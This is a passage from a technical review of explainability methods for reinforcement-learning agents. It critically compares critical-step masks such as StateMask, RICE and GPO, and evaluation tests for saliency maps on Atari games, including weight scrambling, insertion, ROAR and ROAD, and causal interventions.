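PPOMask, whose objective is much like RICE's, had lower fidelity scores than StateMask on the four poorly trained agents in the StateMask experiments. But in the eight tasks of the RICE experiments, Cheng and colleagues found that RICE's masks and StateMask's had comparable fidelity, and that both had higher fidelity than randomly chosen steps.

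The difference between the agents may explain this. The weak Breakthrough agent had an average reward of −0.39 on a scale from −1 to 1, so it lost more often than it won, and random moves could easily improve on some of its own. The agents in the RICE experiments had mostly trained until they stopped improving, which makes RICE's assumption about random actions more plausible for them.

Some of them still had serious faults, and the fidelity score is a poor test of whether a mask finds faults. A mask that marks an agent's good moves and misses its mistakes can still score well, because randomising the good moves changes the reward. In one driving example that favours RICE, the agent's car crossed two lanes and later hit another vehicle, and the mask marked the lane change as critical. A direct comparison would apply RICE's objective to StateMask's four weak agents, but the two sets of experiments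 have no games in common.

### Interfering at the marked steps

If the marked steps decide the result, disturbing the agent at those steps should hurt its performance more than disturbing it elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues tested this by disturbing the agent at 10% of the steps in each game. The table shows the change in the agent's win rate, in percentage points, for steps chosen by each method.

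| Game | StateMask | Lazy-gap | Value function | EDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −84.9 | −36.2 | −0.4 | −63.0 |
| Breakthrough | −88.7 | −18.9 | −18.0 | −6.5 |
| StarCraft II | −83.0 | −72.0 | −77.3 | −70.0 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −35.9 | −28.9 | −14.8 | −2.6 |
| Connect 4 | −35.4 | −22.6 | −26.3 | −33.3 |
| DouDizhu | −29.9 | −25.2 | −18.6 | −0.3 |

The Pong agent normally won about 91% of points, but it won about 6% when there was interference at the steps StateMask selected. The value function's figure was −0.4, probably because it gives high ratings to moments such as those after a kill shot, when the agent's actions no longer matter.

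StateMask's lead is sometimes unclear. In Connect 4 it beat EDGE by 2 points, but its own result had a standard deviation of 3. The differences also shrink as the interference grows. With interference at 30% of steps in You-Shall-Not-Pass, StateMask, the lazy-gap and the value function all reduced the win rate by about 62 points. This experiment is designed much like the fidelity test, so it is more useful for showing the practical size of the effect than as independent support.

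### Retraining from the marked steps

Cheng and colleagues also used the masks to improve agents. They replayed recorded games up to the most critical run of steps and continued training from there. The win rate rose by 1.87 points in Pong, 2.42 in You-Shall-Not-Pass, 2.40 in Connect 4 and 0.47 in DouDizhu. These gains are small, partly because some of the agents were already strong.

Weak agents gained much more, but the choice of method often made little difference. In Breakthrough, the gain was 69.0 points with StateMask and between 65.8 and 68.8 with the other three methods. In Connect 4, it was 37.6 with StateMask, 36.2 with the lazy-gap and 35.8 with the value function. Most of the improvement therefore came from the additional training. To measure the mask's contribution, the researchers would have had to compare these gains with those from retraining at randomly chosen moments.

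The RICE experiments include that comparison and a change to the retraining. Training only from critical states can improve an agent's performance from those states without making it better at reaching them. Cheng and colleagues demonstrated this on a security research task in which an agent modifies malicious files to test whether a detector still recognises them. Before retraining, the agent succeeded 33.8% of the time. After retraining from critical states alone, it succeeded 50.8% of the time when the test began at such states, but only 36.2% from the normal start.

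RICE instead usually starts a quarter or a half of the training games at a critical state and the rest at the normal start. This raised the success rate to 58.4% when the agent played from the normal start. RICE also gives the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, which raised that rate to 68.2%.

To isolate the effect of the mask, the researchers ran the same procedure with randomly chosen states from the agent's own games. The last column below shows how much of RICE's improvement the random states also produced.

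| Task | Before | Random states | Marked states | Share of gain from random states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559 | 3,649 | 3,664 | 86% |
| Walker2d | 3,769 | 3,970 | 3,983 | 94% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 | 2,132 | 2,139 | 94% |
| Reacher | −5.79 | −3.11 | −2.66 | 86% |
| Malicious files | 42.2 | 48.6 | 57.5 | 42% |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.4 | 15.1 | 16.6 | 33% |
| Driving | 10.3 | 11.7 | 17.0 | 21% |
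| Network defence | −23.6 | −25.9 | −20.0 | None |

The mask added little in the first four tasks, which involve simulated bodies. The 15-point difference in Hopper is smaller than the standard deviation of either result. In driving and network defence, choosing states with the mask accounted for most or all of the gain, and using random states left the network-defence agent worse than before. The result for malicious files is less certain because the standard deviations are around 8 points.

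A likely reason is that Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah reward the agent at every step for moving forward with a repeated gait, so one moment is much like another, whereas a single lane change can ruin a whole drive. This explanation fits a result from Cheng and colleagues, who found that the states chosen by the mask had a clearer advantage over random ones in versions of the three tasks that reward the agent only after it has travelled some distance.

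Retraining only from critical states, as in the StateMask experiments, reduced the driving agent's reward from 10.3 to 7.6. RICE's full procedure brought the reward to 16.3 with states from the original StateMask and 17.0 with states from RICE's own mask, so the choice of mask made little difference.

Cheng and colleagues also argue theoretically that marked states are better starting points than random ones. Their argument treats sampling by importance as equivalent to sampling from the games of a better agent, and it assumes that an action's importance increases with its Q-value. This assumption can fail, because if every action in a state has a Q-value of 1, the Q-values are high but the choice of action doesn't matter. The experiments therefore support the method better than the proof does.

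The malicious-file task also produced the most concrete example of a mask helping developers. The agent repeated one action several times in a row and received a similar reward each time, but the mask marked only the first repetition as important. This mismatch led the researchers to find that the reward function compared each new state with the start of the game instead of with the previous state. They corrected this error and also tripled the intermediate rewards. An agent trained with the new rewards succeeded 72.0% of the time, up from 42.2%. Because they made both changes together, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from correcting the error.

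### Resampling the steps of a language model

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GPO*, apply the idea of restarting from a critical step to language models that solve problems in writing. The team includes researchers who worked on StateMask and RICE. They treat each line of a model's reasoning as one step, but they don't train a mask network or insert random actions, since random text would make the rest of the solution meaningless. Instead, they stop after each step, let the model complete the solution several times, and count how often the answer is correct. A step's importance is the increase in that success rate:

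$$A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1}$$

Suppose one of four completions is correct after the first step and three of four after the second. The second step then has an advantage of 0.5. The method picks the step with the largest advantage, generates new solutions from that point, and trains the model on them.

Four completions give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If the true rate is 0.5, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.25, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard deviation of about 0.35, so chance will decide some of the selections. The selection still helped on the mathematics benchmark MATH, where a model trained with PPO reached 79.6%. Restarting from random steps raised this to 79.9%, and restarting from the selected steps raised it to 87.9%. On each of two sets of competition problems from the American exam AIME, the gain over PPO was 3.3 percentage points,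 or one problem out of 30.

The method made PPO training take about 1.9 times as long. Yu and colleagues also showed 50 students five solutions and asked them to choose the most critical step in each from four options. Between 44% and 88% chose the step the method had selected, compared with 25% expected by guessing. The researchers leave open whether a trained explainer such as EDGE would identify critical steps with higher fidelity, and note that no automatic benchmark exists for this purpose.

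### Masks for several agents

StateMask can explain an agent that plays with or against others, but it treats the others as part of the environment. *MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) gives every agent its own mask network and lets the agents share the states they have found critical, so each agent spends less time perturbing similar states. It trains the policies and masks together, so it doesn't explain an existing agent with fixed weights.

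Maliha and Hougen give the mask's loss as the squared difference between its average output and 0.5. A mask that outputs 0.5 at every step would reduce this loss to zero without identifying which steps matter. Anything the mask learns about importance must therefore come from an additional term for preserving the reward, which they describe only briefly.

They report that random actions at the marked steps reduced the reward by 15.0% to 16.2% in four games, compared with 11.6% to 12.4% for StateMask. There are several reasons to doubt these results:

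- Maliha and Hougen explain that a larger drop indicates a better explanation, but then describe their method as having the smallest drop.
- Each of the four older methods has exactly the same score in all four games on a measure of how much the perturbations change the policy. On a measure of agreement between agents, their scores are identical in three of the games.
- The average reward in Pong is 22.5, although the maximum in the standard game is 21.

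The Pong agents also played in separate copies of the game, so that experiment tests whether agents learn faster by sharing information, not whether the masks can explain how agents affect one another. The driving and football experiments are more relevant to that question, but the football experiment includes only one earlier method for comparison.

### What the masks require

Training a mask network means letting an agent act at random thousands of times, which would be dangerous with a real car. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend using a simulator. Retraining with RICE also requires returning the environment to a chosen state. A simulator can usually do this, but repeating the same actions in the real world may lead to a different state.

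RICE also depends on the agent's existing skill. In Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the researchers used an agent that had barely left its starting point. None of the states it had visited was a useful place to restart, and RICE did no better than the exploration bonus alone. Cheng and colleagues also note that an agent learns little from more practice at a critical state where it already takes the best action, and they suggest filtering out such states.

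Even with an accurate mask, people have to do much of the explaining. In their survey, Cheng and colleagues write that a user has to examine many frames and work out what strategy connects them. They propose using models that process both images and text to turn critical states into a written account of the agent's strategy. This account would need its own fidelity test, because randomising the marked actions can't show whether a description of the agent's reasons is correct.

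## Automatic tests of saliency maps

Researchers don't know which pixels an agent really used, so they test saliency maps for properties that a correct map ought to have. In one standard test, they scramble the network's weights and check that the map changes. In the other, they remove or restore parts of the input in order of saliency and track the network's output. Both tests come from research on image classifiers.

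### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that if a saliency map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when the learning is destroyed. They replaced the weights of the last layer with random numbers and redrew the map, then randomised each earlier layer in turn until the whole network was random. At each stage they compared the new map with the original, for example by rank correlation, which is 1 if both maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

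Plain gradient maps changed considerably in both versions. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during backpropagation, hardly changed even when every weight was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines without any access to the network. A person looking at such a map of a bird would see its neat outline and might well find the map convincing.

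Other results depended on how the researchers compared the maps. With integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients while the image fades in from black, the bird was still recognisable in the map after they scrambled several layers. The rank correlation stayed high when they ignored the signs of the scores, but fell to about zero when they included the signs.

A map can pass this test by depending on every weight and still mark the wrong pixels. Failing the test is also less conclusive than it first seemed, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task and the data. On composite images, where only one of several objects determined the label, guided backpropagation marked the correct object and passed. If an image contains only one object, trained and random networks may both respond mainly to that object, so similar maps are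 less surprising.

### Five methods on four games

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2022) applied both kinds of test to DQN agents. The agents played Breakout and Space Invaders very well, but Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite, a game of hopping across ice floes, badly. The researchers used 1,000 states from each game and compared five methods:

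- Occlusion sensitivity paints over a small square and scores it by the fall in the chosen action's Q-value.
- The blur of Greydanus and colleagues scores a patch by half the squared change in all the Q-values.
- SARFA scores a patch by its effect on the chosen action relative to the others.
- RISE multiplies the frame by many random masks. A pixel's score is high if the Q-value tends to be high when that pixel is visible.
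- LIME divides the frame into patches of similar pixels, blacks out random combinations of them, and fits a linear model that predicts the Q-value from the patches left visible. The model's weights are the scores.

Most of the maps changed a lot when the researchers scrambled the network's weights. LIME's maps stayed similar on one measure, which compares edges, probably because LIME divides a frame into the same patches whatever the network. The blur method had a more serious problem, because its maps depended little on the output layer, which turns the network's features into Q-values. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference, but replacing the method's formula with that of occlusion sensitivity made the maps far more dependent on the weights. Huber, Limmer and André attribute the weak dependence to the original formula's use of all the actions, and present the result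 as the first computational evidence for the same criticism by Puri and colleagues.

However, the new formula also doesn't square the changes, which could explain the result by itself. Suppose perturbing patch A changes one feature in the last hidden layer by 3, perturbing patch B changes another by 3, and perturbing patch C changes neither. If the chosen action's weights on the two features are 1 and −1, its Q-value changes by 3, −3 and 0. If the weights are scrambled to −1 and −1, the changes become −3, −3 and 0, which ranks the patches differently. The squared changes are 9, 9 and 0 with either set of weights. Testing a formula that squares the change in only the chosen action's Q-value would distinguish the two explanations.

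### Restoring the frame in order of saliency

Input degradation usually means deletion, in which the researcher removes the most salient pixels first and the output should fall quickly. Huber, Limmer and André considered deletion too similar to the way perturbation methods compute their scores, so they used insertion instead. They start with an entirely black or random-noise frame and restore 84 pixels at a time, most salient first, until all 7,056 are back. The score is the area under the curve of the agent's output. If the output rises from 0 to 0.8 when half the pixels are back and to 1 when all are, the area is 0.65. If the output is only 0.2 at the halfway point, the area is 0.35.

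Because a Q-value mixes the value of the state with the value of the action, they track two outputs. One is the chosen action's Q-value divided by its value on the full frame. The other is an estimate of the advantage, which subtracts the average over all actions:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} Q(s,b)$$

Adding 1 to every Q-value changes the first output but not the second.

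Each method has settings, such as the patch size, that affect its maps. The researchers tried 4,918 combinations of settings on ten states. For each method, they kept the combination with the best insertion scores among those that took up to about three seconds per map. The table shows the average areas when the frame starts black. The LIME column uses one of the three ways they tested of dividing the frame, and the last column is for maps made of random numbers.

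| Game and output | Occlusion | Blur | SARFA | RISE | LIME | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, Q-value | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.47 | 0.53 |
| Breakout, Q-value | 3.16 | 3.04 | 1.97 | 3.39 | 6.12 | 2.13 |
| Frostbite, Q-value | 5.65 | 0.58 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 3.25 | 0.51 |
| Space Invaders, Q-value | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, advantage | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
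| Breakout, advantage | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Frostbite, advantage | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders, advantage | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

In all four games, occlusion scored higher than SARFA on the Q-value but lower on the advantage. The scores vary widely between states (the 3.08 for occlusion in Ms. Pac-Man has a standard deviation of 3.2), but the pattern makes sense. A player doesn't need the score to choose a move, and none of the SARFA maps that the researchers looked at in Ms. Pac-Man marked the score display, while the other methods frequently did.

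The curve ends at 1, so an area above 1 in the Q-value rows means that the partly restored frames had higher Q-values, on average, than the complete frame. In Ms. Pac-Man this could happen if the test restored the pellets before the ghosts. Occlusion gives a ghost a negative score if hiding it raises the Q-value, so the ghost is restored last and the area is large. The blur squares the change, so the ghost gets a high score, is restored early and lowers the area. The insertion test therefore gives higher scores to maps that highlight what raises the output, so the blur's low scores don't show that it misses what influences the agent.

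### Which output and which fill

When the frame started out as random noise, most of the differences disappeared or reversed. On the advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps beat all five methods. The researchers suspected the colour that the methods themselves used to cover things up, so they tested occlusion again with grey squares and SARFA with a blur. These are the results for Ms. Pac-Man:

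| Map | Output | Area, starting from black | Area, starting from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black | Q-value | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion with grey | Q-value | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random | Q-value | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| SARFA with black | Advantage | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blur | Advantage | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Random | Advantage | 0.06 | −0.22 |

Each version did well only when its fill resembled the test's. Grey probably suits the noise test because the noise has the same average brightness as mid-grey. RISE came closest to working in every condition, but it did considerably worse than a method matched to the condition.

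Huber, Limmer and André conclude that the choice of method should depend on what the map is meant to explain and which kind of perturbation is meaningful in the game. SARFA worked best for explaining the agent's choice of action, while occlusion and RISE were better suited to explaining its estimate of the state's value. In Ms. Pac-Man, black nearly matches the background, so painting an object black effectively deletes it, and SARFA with black patches shows which objects' presence affected the choice of action. They also advise against adjusting the settings until the maps look reasonable, because this can produce convincing maps that don't match the agent's reasoning.

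### Frames the agent never saw

A frame that is half black or half noise is outside the agent's training distribution, so the output may change because the agent has lost information or because the frame is unfamiliar. The Atari agents sometimes gave a completely covered frame a higher Q-value than the real one, which makes a rise or fall in Q-value during the test hard to interpret.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large the second effect can be. An image classifier correctly classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, but a new network trained on photographs altered this way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the original network failed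 mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

ROAR (short for "remove and retrain") removes the most salient pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. The better the map, the further accuracy should fall. A check on artificial data used 16 features, only four of them informative, and a deliberately bad ranking that put those four last. Accuracy fell early without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it held until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to disappear. On photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking.

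Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is different from the one that produced the maps. They argue that a fall in accuracy still suggests the removed pixels were informative to the original network. If accuracy doesn't fall, the original network may have ignored those pixels, or the same information may be available elsewhere in the image.

Retraining causes more trouble with an agent. Suppose a Pong agent follows the ball and a correct map highlights the ball. If a researcher hides the ball and retrains the agent, the new agent can learn to follow the opponent's paddle instead, because its height almost matches the ball's. The new agent may play just as well, in which case the correct map would get a bad ROAR score. The new agent also acts differently, so it encounters different frames from the ones the original maps explained.

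### Filling the gaps more plausibly

An alternative is to keep the network and make the altered images less strange. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, also wanted to hide the shape of the removed region, which stays visible with a constant fill and can give away the label, much as the mask networks discussed earlier can encode an answer in a mask. They trained a classifier on the shapes alone, and it was right almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for full images.

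Their test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

If the direct neighbours all have brightness 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel gets 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, the method solves their equations together.

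The new fill made the test more consistent. The test should rank explanation methods in the same order whether the most important or the least important pixels are removed first. The correlation between these two rankings was −0.01 with a constant fill and retraining, and 0.61 with the new fill. The new fill also made retraining nearly redundant, since the rankings with and without retraining had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. Without retraining, evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of 3,903.

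Skipping retraining is attractive for agents because the target agent stays fixed. But Rong and colleagues designed their method of filling in removed pixels for photographs. In an Atari frame, replacing a two-pixel ball with an average of its surroundings in effect erases it. The added noise would also stand out against the perfectly flat background.

A map can score well on ROAR or ROAD without being informative. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred finished saliency maps of photographs. Blurring uses nothing from the network, so it can't add information about it. Yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD. This is probably because removing pixels according to a blurred map takes out connected regions, which are harder to reconstruct from their surroundings. On bird photographs, a retrained network was 71% accurate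 after a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28% accurate after the removal of one random rectangle of the same area. For Atari agents, this bias would favour methods that slide a patch across the frame over gradient maps, which mark scattered specks.

The choice of fill remains a problem in recent work. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested saliency maps for a network that classifies breast MRI scans. When they blacked out regions in order of saliency, the area under the confidence curve was 0.346 for the best method and 0.355 for random maps (lower is better). When they instead used attention masking, which excludes a region from a transformer's computation rather than painting over it, the areas were 0.336 and 0.512, a much clearer advantage over random maps. The study covers a single network with an accuracy of 57%, and attention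 masking isn't available for the convolutional networks that most Atari agents use.

Poolpol and colleagues also found that a method's score depended on whether its maps explained one class or all of them. With attention masking, averaging one method's maps over the classes worsened its area from 0.336 to 0.475. The comparison between the blur and SARFA has the same problem, because the blur combines all the actions while the insertion test tracks only one.

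### When the test resembles the method

Occlusion sensitivity blacks out one square at a time and measures the fall in the Q-value. A deletion test with black squares blacks out many squares cumulatively, starting with those that occlusion ranked highest. If the effects of single squares added up, occlusion's order would be the best possible one for this test. A good result would therefore show that the effects add up, but not that blacking out squares is a sensible way to test the agent. Suppose a black square in a maze wall lowers the Q-value only because no training frame had one. Occlusion would mark the walls as important, and its map would still do well on the deletion test.

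Zuo and colleagues trained VisionMask to produce masks that preserve the agent's action, and one of their tests counts how often the masks do so. In Enduro, SARFA's maps preserved the action in only 27.9% of frames, far fewer than VisionMask's. But on a deletion test, where lower is better, SARFA scored 33.3 and VisionMask 32.9. VisionMask kept its lead on an insertion test in Seaquest, where it scored 34.3 and SARFA 8.7. Zuo and colleagues also measured robustness, meaning how little a map changes when the input changes slightly. RISE's nearly uniform maps were the most robust in all six environments, but a completely uniform map would be perfectly robust without showing which parts of the image matter.

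*DeepFaith* (2025) derives the properties a saliency map would need to be optimal under ten common measures, including deletion and insertion, and trains a network to produce such maps. Because the network is trained to do well on those measures, good scores on them are not independent evidence that its maps are right.

A comparison is fairer if the test uses a different fill from every method being compared, but the grey and black results above show that this can make good maps look bad. Beylier and colleagues assume that saliency maps have no ground truth, so they check whether a finding holds across several kinds of map and whether it matches the agent's behaviour. They also draw maps of the same frames throughout training. Only the weights change, so a map that changes can't be just an edge detector. This is a sanity check that needs no scrambling. Agreement between methods is weaker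 evidence, because methods that cover regions in similar ways can share the same error.

### A machine with known answers

The hint-pixel experiment had a known answer because Greydanus and colleagues had added the hint to the frames. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) look for known answers in the console instead. The Atari 2600 is complicated enough to be interesting, but people know exactly how it works. They rewrote the console as two separate programs, and in all 64 games they tested, both matched a standard emulator in every byte of memory and every pixel on the screen.

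Unlike an ordinary emulator, these programs also provide gradients, which can trace a pixel back to a byte of memory, an instruction in the game or a movement of the joystick. The console works in discrete steps, where a derivative is zero or undefined. The programs therefore combine each exact value with a smooth approximation of it:

$$\text{value} = \text{smooth} + \operatorname{sg}(\text{exact} - \text{smooth})$$

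The function $\operatorname{sg}$ leaves a number unchanged but treats it as a constant when computing gradients. If the exact value is 1 and the smooth one is 0.8, the program continues with 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, so the game runs exactly as it should, but the gradient comes from the smooth version.

Maier and colleagues demonstrated this on Space Invaders. Pushing the joystick to the right moves the cannon, but the ordinary gradient from joystick to screen was zero because the game stores the cannon's position as a whole number. A saliency map made from this gradient would wrongly show that the joystick had no effect. After they made the position smooth when computing the gradient, the entire gradient fell on the cannon. In the reverse direction, the gradient for moving the cannon right was +35.7 for pushing right, −35.7 for pushing left and zero for up and down, which matches how the game works.

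Researchers could now run an explanation method on the console and score its output against the known mechanism. Maier and colleagues have not yet ranked any methods this way or studied a learned agent. The gradients mainly help to test gradient methods, since researchers can already check a perturbation on an ordinary emulator by changing a byte of memory and running the game again. Because the known mechanism is the console's, researchers can use it to establish which byte puts the ball on the screen, but not whether an agent's network used the ball to choose its move.

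## Do claims drawn from saliency maps survive changes to the game?

Knowing how the console works lets researchers change a game precisely and check a claim about an agent against what happens, though it doesn't reveal how the agent works. For example, an agent that aims at gaps in the Breakout wall should do so whether the gap is on the left or the right. Atrey, Clary and Jensen ran tests of this kind in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, after checking how often other researchers had done so.

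### Forty-six claims, three tests

A search of 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of saliency map found 11 that used maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. Those 11 papers drew 46 claims from the maps.

| Kind of map | Claims | Propose an explanation | Tested by experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Blurred patches | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Erased objects | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
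| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

All 46 claims included the interpretation that the agent was focusing on the bright regions. Forty also included a hypothesis about what the agent had learned or why it acted as it did.

Maps of one Ms. Pac-Man agent suggested that it had memorised positions, so researchers placed an extra pellet beside its usual route. The agent went past without eating it. They also turned a formation of aliens upside down in Space Invaders. The agent playing that game kept shooting from the left edge, as it had before, and failed to clear them. In a third test, researchers suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface when its air ran low. They let it play several games and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

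Eight of the untested claims come from Greydanus and colleagues, including those about aiming in Space Invaders and overfitting in Pong. Their hint-pixel experiment tested the maps on specially trained agents, so it doesn't directly support any of the eight. The survey covers work up to 2019, so its figure of 7% describes early practice.

Some claims are hard to test as worded. Zahavy and colleagues wrote that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues doubt that any observation could refute this. A more specific version would be testable. If the agent confuses divers with enemies, replacing the diver with an enemy in the same place should leave its action probabilities roughly unchanged.

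### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Atrey and colleagues describe an agent and its game as a loop of causes:

$$\text{game state} \xrightarrow{\;F\;} \text{pixels} \rightarrow \text{logits} \rightarrow \text{action} \rightarrow \text{next game state}$$

$F$ is the process by which the game draws the screen. A blur changes the pixels after $F$ has rendered them, and usually creates a frame that no game state could produce. A person interpreting the map infers a concept such as "tunnel" from the bright pixels and the agent's behaviour. But changing the pixels need not change that concept, so a change in the logits is weak evidence that the agent uses the concept.

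They therefore sort interventions by what they change:

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changed | Same | Same | Noise too faint for a person to see |
| Semantics-preserving | Changed | Changed | Same | Mirroring the brick wall |
| Fat-hand | Changed | Changed | Changed | Moving the player somewhere else |

In research on causality, a "fat-hand" intervention alters more than the researcher intended. Blurring a patch is a distortion, but erasing a whole object may belong in another row, because a frame with one ghost painted out can look just like a frame from a game state without that ghost.

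The same intervention can belong in different rows for different claims. Sliding the Breakout wall sideways preserves the shape of a tunnel but changes its distance from the ball. This makes it a fair test of whether the agent recognises tunnels, but a fat-hand intervention for a claim about shots from a certain angle.

To make claims testable, Atrey and colleagues recommend a template:

{concept set X} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}.

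For tunnelling, the claim is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. The template separates what the map shows from two further testable claims, one about what the network has learned and one about what the agent does.

Checking claims drawn from saliency maps requires a game that researchers can edit. *ToyBox* (2018) provides re-created Atari games with adjustable parameters, so a researcher can put a gap in a chosen place in Breakout's wall and get an ordinary frame showing it. The paper uses Breakout to turn speculation about agents into three testable behavioural requirements. A longer paper, *Toybox* (2019), reports that three training algorithms performed similarly on three re-created games and the originals, and adds four behavioural tests as case studies.

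Atrey and colleagues used this software with one actor-critic agent for Breakout and one for Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player must travel every passage while avoiding enemies. For each altered state they drew Jacobian, blur and object maps, and measured an object's saliency as the average within a box around it.

### A tunnel in a different place

In the Breakout frame they started from, the blur map was bright around a tunnel on the right of the wall. They mirrored the wall alone, then the wall, ball and paddle together. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel. The pattern did not carry over to either mirrored frame.

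Sliding the wall gave a similar result. The tunnel became less salient as it moved left and more so as it moved right. The paddle was on the right, so this could have reflected the tunnel's distance from the paddle, but moving the ball and paddle to the far left as well did not restore the pattern. Atrey and colleagues conclude that the saliency depended heavily on location, and that high saliency just after a tunnel appears doesn't show that the agent responds to tunnels as such.

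The experiment measured only saliency, so it did not test the last part of the hypothesis, which concerns where the agent hits the ball. An agent could hit the ball towards a tunnel on the left even though blurring that tunnel hardly changed its logits, for example if it could work out the tunnel's position from the bricks around the blurred patch. Letting the agent play on from the mirrored state and counting how many balls went through the tunnel would have tested the behaviour directly.

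### The score in Amidar

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. This may be because the agent had learned to use the score to decide which way to turn. The game is deterministic, so a given score tends to appear at the same point on the same path.

Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways, recorded 50 samples of the first 1,000 time steps for each, and compared them with normal play. The table shows the correlation between the difference in reward and the difference in the score's saliency.

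| Change to the displayed score | Object map | Blur map | Jacobian map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | – |
| Random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed at one number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Starting at 3,000 and falling by 1 to 20 per step | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

All four changes affected the reward, usually because the agent died earlier, but the saliency of the score stayed close to its normal pattern. The correlations are small. Even a correlation of 0.274 means that one difference accounts for only about 7.5% of the variation in the other. Atrey and colleagues write that the correlations for object maps were insignificant for all but one of the changes, but their appendix reports p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. These p-values are unreliable anyway, because successive time steps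 in a game are far from independent. The researchers also froze the reward and set the saliency to zero after the agent died, so an early death changed both at once and may have produced some of the correlation.

They conclude that saliency underdetermines behaviour, meaning that the same map is compatible with very different play. A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent chooses between left, with a logit of 0, and right, with a logit of +1 when the score is the one it expects at that junction, −1 when the score is wrong, and 0 when the score is hidden. The blur score is half the squared change in the logits:

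| Displayed score | Logit for right | Logit with score hidden | Saliency | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | +1 | 0 | 0.5 | Right |
| Wrong | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | Left |

The saliency map highlights the score equally in both frames, but the agent turns in opposite directions. The map is correct both times, because hiding the score changes the logits by the same amount.

The Amidar result therefore supports the map more than it undermines it, because the map indicated that the score mattered to the agent, and changing the score made the agent play worse. The result is also compatible with the agent using the score as a guide, but it doesn't prove that the agent did so. A score of 3,000 early in the game, or one that jumps at random, may just have disrupted the network.

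### Enemies near and far

In the third case study, Atrey and colleagues watched Amidar and had the impression that enemies became more salient as they approached the player. That would fit an agent that had learned to recognise and avoid nearby enemies. They measured the distance and saliency of five enemies over 1,000 frames of normal play, then moved enemies closer to the player or further away and measured again. A negative correlation in the table means that closer enemies were more salient.

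| Enemy | Object map, normal play | Object map, enemy moved | Blur map, normal play | Blur map, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

The −0.298 is almost certainly a misprint for −0.0298, because the reported p-value of 0.35 fits only the latter. With that correction, the object maps show little consistent relation in normal play, and moving the enemies had effects close to zero.

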